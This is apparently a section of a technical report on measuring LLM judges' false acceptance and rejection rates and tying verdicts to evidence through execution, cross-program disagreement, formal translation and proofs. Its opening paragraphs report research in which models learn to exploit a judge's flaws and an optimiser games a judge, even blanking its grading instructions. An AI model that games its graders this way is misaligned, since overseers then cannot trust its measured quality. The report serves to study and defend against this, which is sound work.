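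A judge accepts fewer wrong answers if it works out its own answer first. In Zhou's tests, a judge told to solve the problem again while checking the answer still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2%. Training with this method kept false acceptances at zero. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it is harder to apply to code because two correct programs can look completely different. A team could run both programs and compare their outputs, but this would not reveal an error if both models had misread the intent in the same way.

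Teams may be able to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produced each kind of faulty output by how often the judge accepted it. A flaw that appears in 2% of outputs and passes 60% of the time earns a reward in 1.2% of all attempts, compared with 0.09% for a flaw that appears in 0.1% of outputs and passes 90% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it started with the flaw that had the highest product. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues had planted the flaws in the models' training data because they rarely occurred naturally, so the experiment shows which flaw a model exploits first but not how often such exploitation arises naturally. People can also deliberately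 exploit a judge's weaknesses, so error rates measured on ordinary work may be too low for hostile submissions.

False rejections can also shape what a model learns. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge deciding which answers earned a reward. Among 750 training questions, a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including ones it had never seen in training. When it could not say "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

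The loss didn't show up in the model's accuracy or its overall refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same damage, because the judges wrongly rejected the same kind of answer. Wrongly accepted answers mostly affected only the question being judged. This is consistent with the experiments above, where the models learned a general way of writing convincing wrong answers rather than particular wrong facts. Yue and Vance didn't test code or policies, but if the pattern holds there, a judge that wrongly rejects an unusual but legitimate kind of rule could teach a generator to stop writing it.

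Optimising a prompt can also exploit a judge, even though it doesn't change the model. In Wahi's system, an optimiser filled the agents' explanations with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agents were no better at finding defects.

Wahi's optimiser also exploited errors outside the judge, so evidence that doesn't come from a model can mislead a system too. A data-loading bug had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from an agent's prompt to match the label. In another case, the optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's code-quality ratings closer to experts' ratings, but it replaced all of the judge's grading instructions with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, and it recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those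 scores happened to be closer to the experts' ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the system selected the broken prompt as the best, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

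## How can a judge's errors be measured and its verdicts tied to evidence?

The formula in the first section gives the faulty share of a judge's approvals, but only if the team knows how much of the work was faulty before review. Most teams don't know this, but they can estimate it from the judge's approval rate once they have measured its two error rates on a labelled sample.

### Correcting an approval rate

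In *Verus-SpecGym*, the judge approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications (a false acceptance rate, a, of 25.7%) and rejected 26 of 336 correct ones (a false rejection rate, r, of 7.7%).

Suppose the same judge reviews a new batch in which an unknown share c is correct. As in the previous section,

approval rate = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a.

Solving for c gives

c = (approval rate − a) / (1 − r − a).

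If the judge approves 80% of the batch, then c = (0.80 − 0.257) / (1 − 0.077 − 0.257) = 0.543 / 0.666, or about 81.5%. The formula dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. At other approval rates they don't:

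| Judge approves | Share that is correct | Faulty share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.5% | 33% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 12% |
| 80% | 81.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 1% |

This judge's raw approval rate overstates the share of work that is correct when that share is below about 77%, and understates it when the share is higher. Correcting an approval rate above 92.3% for the judge's errors would give a share above 100%, which is impossible. Such a rate is either a chance fluctuation or a sign that the measured error rates no longer apply.

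### How precise the estimate is

Both the new batch and the labelled sample are finite, and both add uncertainty. If A is the approval rate, n the size of the new batch, and m_F and m_C the numbers of faulty and correct artifacts in the sample, the standard error of c is approximately

√( A(1 − A)/n + (1 − c)² × a(1 − a)/m_F + c² × r(1 − r)/m_C ) / (1 − r − a).

With the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% confidence interval for 1,000 new artifacts and the *Verus-SpecGym* sample runs from about 76% to 87%. If the sample had only 50 faulty and 50 correct artifacts, the interval would run from about 72% to 95%. Having the judge review more new artifacts shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 4 percentage points either way with the *Verus-SpecGym* sample.

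The best mix of correct and faulty artifacts to label depends on what the team wants to measure. Most of the work in this example is correct, so uncertainty about false rejections contributes over four times as much to the variance as uncertainty about false acceptances. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten artifacts of each kind first and using the results to choose the mix. Here their rule gives roughly two correct artifacts for each faulty one. A team that mainly wants to know how often its judge approves bad work should label more faulty ones.

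Sometimes a team can get a better estimate without the judge. If it has people to label 527 artifacts, they could label a random sample of the new batch and count the correct ones, which would give a margin of about 3 points instead of 5 or 6. Lee and colleagues calculated that when half the work is correct, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and faulty work has to be right at least 85% of the time before the labels are better used to measure its errors. When 90% of the work is correct, the judge has to be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The advantage of measuring the judge's errors is that a team can reuse the error rates for later batches, provided they stay the same.

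### When the new work differs from the sample

The correction still works if the share of correct artifacts changes. A sample that is half faulty can be used to correct the results for a batch that is one tenth faulty, because a and r describe correct and faulty artifacts separately. The correction fails if the judge's error rates change, as they did between versions of a coding agent in Li's study.

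*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why the damage can be so large. The denominator, 1 − r − a, is known as Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves faulty work as often as correct work. Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In the *Verus-SpecGym* example, a one-point mistake in the numerator changes the result by 1.5 points. If J were 0.09, it would change the result by 11 points.

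That value is realistic. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models there led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates was less accurate than making no correction.

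Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator and reporting it with a confidence interval. Another method, PPI++, performed better in the simulations. It starts with the share of correct artifacts in a labelled sample of the generator's work, then adjusts it according to how the judge's approval rate differs between the sample and the full batch. It needs new labels for every generator. Lee and colleagues show that such methods become biased if the share of correct work in the sample differs from that in the batch, so the sample should be drawn at random from the batch.

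### Showing the judge what the program did

One way to reduce a judge's errors, and not just measure them, is to replace part of its task with something a computer can observe.

Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, describe a model that had to check a program for a coin game between Alice and Bob. The model traced the code for one input, got "Bob" as the winner and approved the program. The requirement said that Alice goes first, so she should have won. The model had followed the code instead of the requirement. Their system, TRAILS, avoids this by hiding the code from the judge:

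1. A model reads the requirement, lists scenarios to test and writes inputs for each.
2. The system runs the program on those inputs and records the outputs.
3. A judge sees the requirement, one input and its output, and decides whether the output is right.
4. The system approves the program if enough of the outputs pass. A threshold of 80% generally worked best.

The researchers tested three mid-size open models on two sets of contest problems. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for chance. A judge that read the code and reasoned step by step scored between 0.19 and 0.61 across the six combinations of model and problem set. TRAILS scored between 0.25 and 0.66 and beat that judge in every combination. The paper's headline gain of 39% is a rise from 0.19 to 0.26 at a slightly lower threshold, so the verdicts on those problems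 were still poor. TRAILS also used 12 to 22 times as many tokens, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same problems on which they report results.

Running the program shows what it does on the chosen inputs, but a team still has to trust the choice of inputs and the judge's reading of the requirement. TRAILS discards inputs that crash the program, because the inputs themselves may be invalid. In one faulty program, every input with x greater than y caused endless recursion, so TRAILS kept only the inputs that worked. In another, the bug affected only substrings that don't start at the first letter, a case the models rarely included.

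For the refund rule, a judge would spot a second $300 refund on the same order much more easily than the error in the code, but only if the test scenarios included a second refund. The 80% threshold is also too lenient for this rule. TRAILS tests at most nine inputs per program, so a program could allow one forbidden refund, get the other eight cases right and still pass. A team checking a policy should investigate every output the judge marks wrong.

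### Comparing several attempts

A team can find some errors without a judge by generating several programs for the same requirement and running them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs where only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. Let E be the chance that a randomly chosen program is wrong on a random input, and I the chance that two such programs disagree. They can disagree only if at least one is wrong, which has a chance of at most 2E, so E is at least I/2. If pairs of programs disagree 10% of the time, the programs are wrong at least 5% of the time.

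One experiment tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. The ten programs disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where a model made errors. When all ten agreed, the average error was 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11% over all tasks, and 19% on MBPP, compared with 30%. Some of the MBPP error may come from ambiguous task descriptions that every program interpreted differently from the reference solution.

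Generating more programs per task reveals more errors but costs more. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors at a cost of about $2, ten revealed 72% for about $9, and fifty revealed 81% for about $44. Adding programs would not reveal a misreading that all of them share.

The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on each input having exactly one correct output. If a requirement allows several, two correct programs can produce different outputs. The difference may still be useful, since it shows a choice the requirement left open.

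Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use disagreement to find such choices. Their system, VERIMED, has a model translate each requirement into logic five times. The solver Z3 then checks whether the versions are equivalent and, if they aren't, returns a case where they differ. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced conflicting translations. Two of the requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200. For a temperature range, they disagreed about whether 33°C itself was allowed.

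A model then used the solver's examples to rewrite the 12 requirements until the five translations of each one agreed. This made the wording precise, but it doesn't show that the model chose the right meaning. The people responsible for the machine need to decide which threshold should apply at 200 mL/min. VERIMED shows them the rewritten text, and they need to check the meaning the model chose, not just whether the wording is clear. Hall and Eiers state that the method does not directly measure whether a translation matches the intent. It also simplifies requirements about time, such as the requirement that a pump stop and remain stopped.

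The solver's examples also helped models. On 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given state, a model got 80% right after up to five repairs when it was told which requirements its answer had violated, and 98.5% when it also received a concrete counterexample. Answers were graded against the formal translation, so the test measures consistency with that translation.

### Asking the person who wrote the requirement

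Another approach is to have the user approve a formal statement that is close to ordinary English. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, or between that machine and the one running Ansible. All six models tested treated the file as being on the machine running Ansible. In the paper's system, Astrogator, the user would confirm a query such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. A verifier then compares the generated program with the query.

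The team had six models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks and tested the programs on virtual machines. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, a false rejection rate of 17% and a false acceptance rate of 8%. Because only about a quarter of the programs were correct, a fifth of the accepted ones were incorrect.

In 61 of the 70 false acceptances, the program would have worked under extra assumptions, which Astrogator lists for the user. On the copying task, it accepted 49 programs that took the file from the wrong machine, because the result would be right if that machine held a file with the same contents. A user who read this assumption could easily reject it.

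No users took part in the experiment, however, and the researchers wrote the queries by hand, so it doesn't show how often people would approve a wrong query or overlook a bad assumption. Users must also trust a hand-built list of facts, such as the name of each software package. The list caused some of the false rejections because it gave only one acceptable answer where several would work.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) instead asks the person who made a request about specific cases. Its Formal Context Protocol distinguishes conformance, whether the artifact satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, from fidelity, whether that reading matches what the requester meant. A solver can often decide conformance, but no program can decide fidelity. A program can still find a case on which two readings differ and ask the requester which outcome is right.

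In FCP, two models translate each requirement into logic without seeing the code or each other's work. Solvers compare the translations, look for contradictions between requirements and check the code. One test request described an online checkout with free shipping on orders of $50 or more and a rule that adding items must never lower the amount charged. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping and a $50.00 order costs $50.00. Three Claude models identified the conflict, resolved it in different ways, and wrote between 134 and 745 tests each. Every program passed its own tests but broke a rule. FCP found the two conflicting orders before any code existed.

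Across ten such tasks, all 33 violations of the requirements passed the models' own tests, while three passed FCP. On four hardware designs, 56 of 244 violated requirements passed the assertions a model had written, and none passed FCP. These results depend on Shashank's own reading of each request, which he wrote with help from a model. He also planted the conflicts. The experiments used only Claude models.

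In the hardware tests, the two translations of a requirement differed in 45 cases, and at least one was wrong each time. When they agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. FCP's three false approvals also came from agreement. A gift-card request set a $500 limit on the balance and added a $5 bonus to large deposits, but left unclear whether the bonus counted toward the limit. Both translators and all three programmers assumed that it did. Shashank then added another translator, with instructions to interpret ambiguous phrases differently from the others. This removed the three false approvals, but he designed the step after seeing the failure, and it can help only with phrases that a model has flagged as ambiguous.

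FCP's caution creates work for people. In the hardware tests, it accepted only 7 to 31 of 104 translated requirements without review, depending on the acceptance rule. For one program written from the gift-card request, it certified seven requirements and produced 24 questions. Shashank did not measure how long people would need to answer them.

### What a proof settles

A proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, will reject any invalid proof. This ends the regress from the previous section, but only for the question of whether the code meets the specification.

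A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. FCP proved that the gift-card programs met every requirement under both translations, for call sequences of any length, but both translations still contained the same misreading.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that largely avoids this problem by proving something almost everyone wants. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is too much for people to review, but a proof checker can check the proofs instead.

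The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs concern 239 points where the tests pass data into the libraries. The proofs address whether the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB.

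The proofs don't cover larger inputs or code that the 239 entry points don't reach. They also rely on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, so they would not cover a real machine that behaves differently. But they apply to the compiled code, so they don't depend on trusting the compiler.

The property also doesn't cover what each library is meant to do. An image library could meet it while decoding every picture incorrectly, and a program that ignored its input and exited immediately could meet it too. The same proof for the refund software would show that the software doesn't crash, but not whether it should pay out $600.

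### Where people should look

Human review is most valuable for the requirement, because a mistake there affects every program, test and proof that depends on it. Rereading the requirement is unlikely to be enough, since people may not notice that a sentence has two meanings. It is better to ask them concrete questions, such as which rule applies at exactly 200 mL/min or whether the gift-card bonus counts toward the limit. In FCP, the answer becomes part of the request, so it applies to every program later written from that request.

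The specification or set of rules comes next, especially if a proof depends on it. It is usually much shorter than the proof, but people often miss errors in formal statements, as Kaufman and Murali's experiment showed. Reviewers should therefore also see what the specification allows and forbids in specific cases. For the refund policy, these should include two refunds on one order, a refund that brings the total to exactly $500, and a larger one with a manager's approval.

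A team should review disagreements between programs, translations or judges before most other cases, because they are easy to find and often reveal a real problem. It also needs to review a random sample of approvals, including ones on which every judge agreed with high confidence, because reviewing only disagreements misses the errors its models share.

Suppose the judge from the start of this section reviews 1,000 artifacts and approves 800, of which about 47 are faulty. If people check 50 random approvals, they will find about three of the 47. This hardly improves the batch, but it does measure the judge. If they also check 50 random rejections and find that 16 are correct, the team can estimate everything it needs from current work:

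| | Share of all artifacts | Found correct | Found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80% | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Rejected | 20% | 16 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

Correct artifacts make up 0.80 × 47/50 + 0.20 × 16/50 = 81.6% of the batch, and faulty ones make up the other 18.4%. Faulty artifacts that the judge approved make up 0.80 × 3/50 = 4.8% of the batch, so the false acceptance rate is 4.8/18.4, or about 26%. The same calculation for correct artifacts that the judge rejected gives a false rejection rate of about 8%.

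A sample this small gives an imprecise estimate. If three of 50 approvals are faulty, the true share of faulty approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If the team checks 50 approvals a month and finds three faults each time, the range narrows to about 3% to 10% after four months. The team can combine the months' results only while the generator, the judge and the kind of work stay the same.
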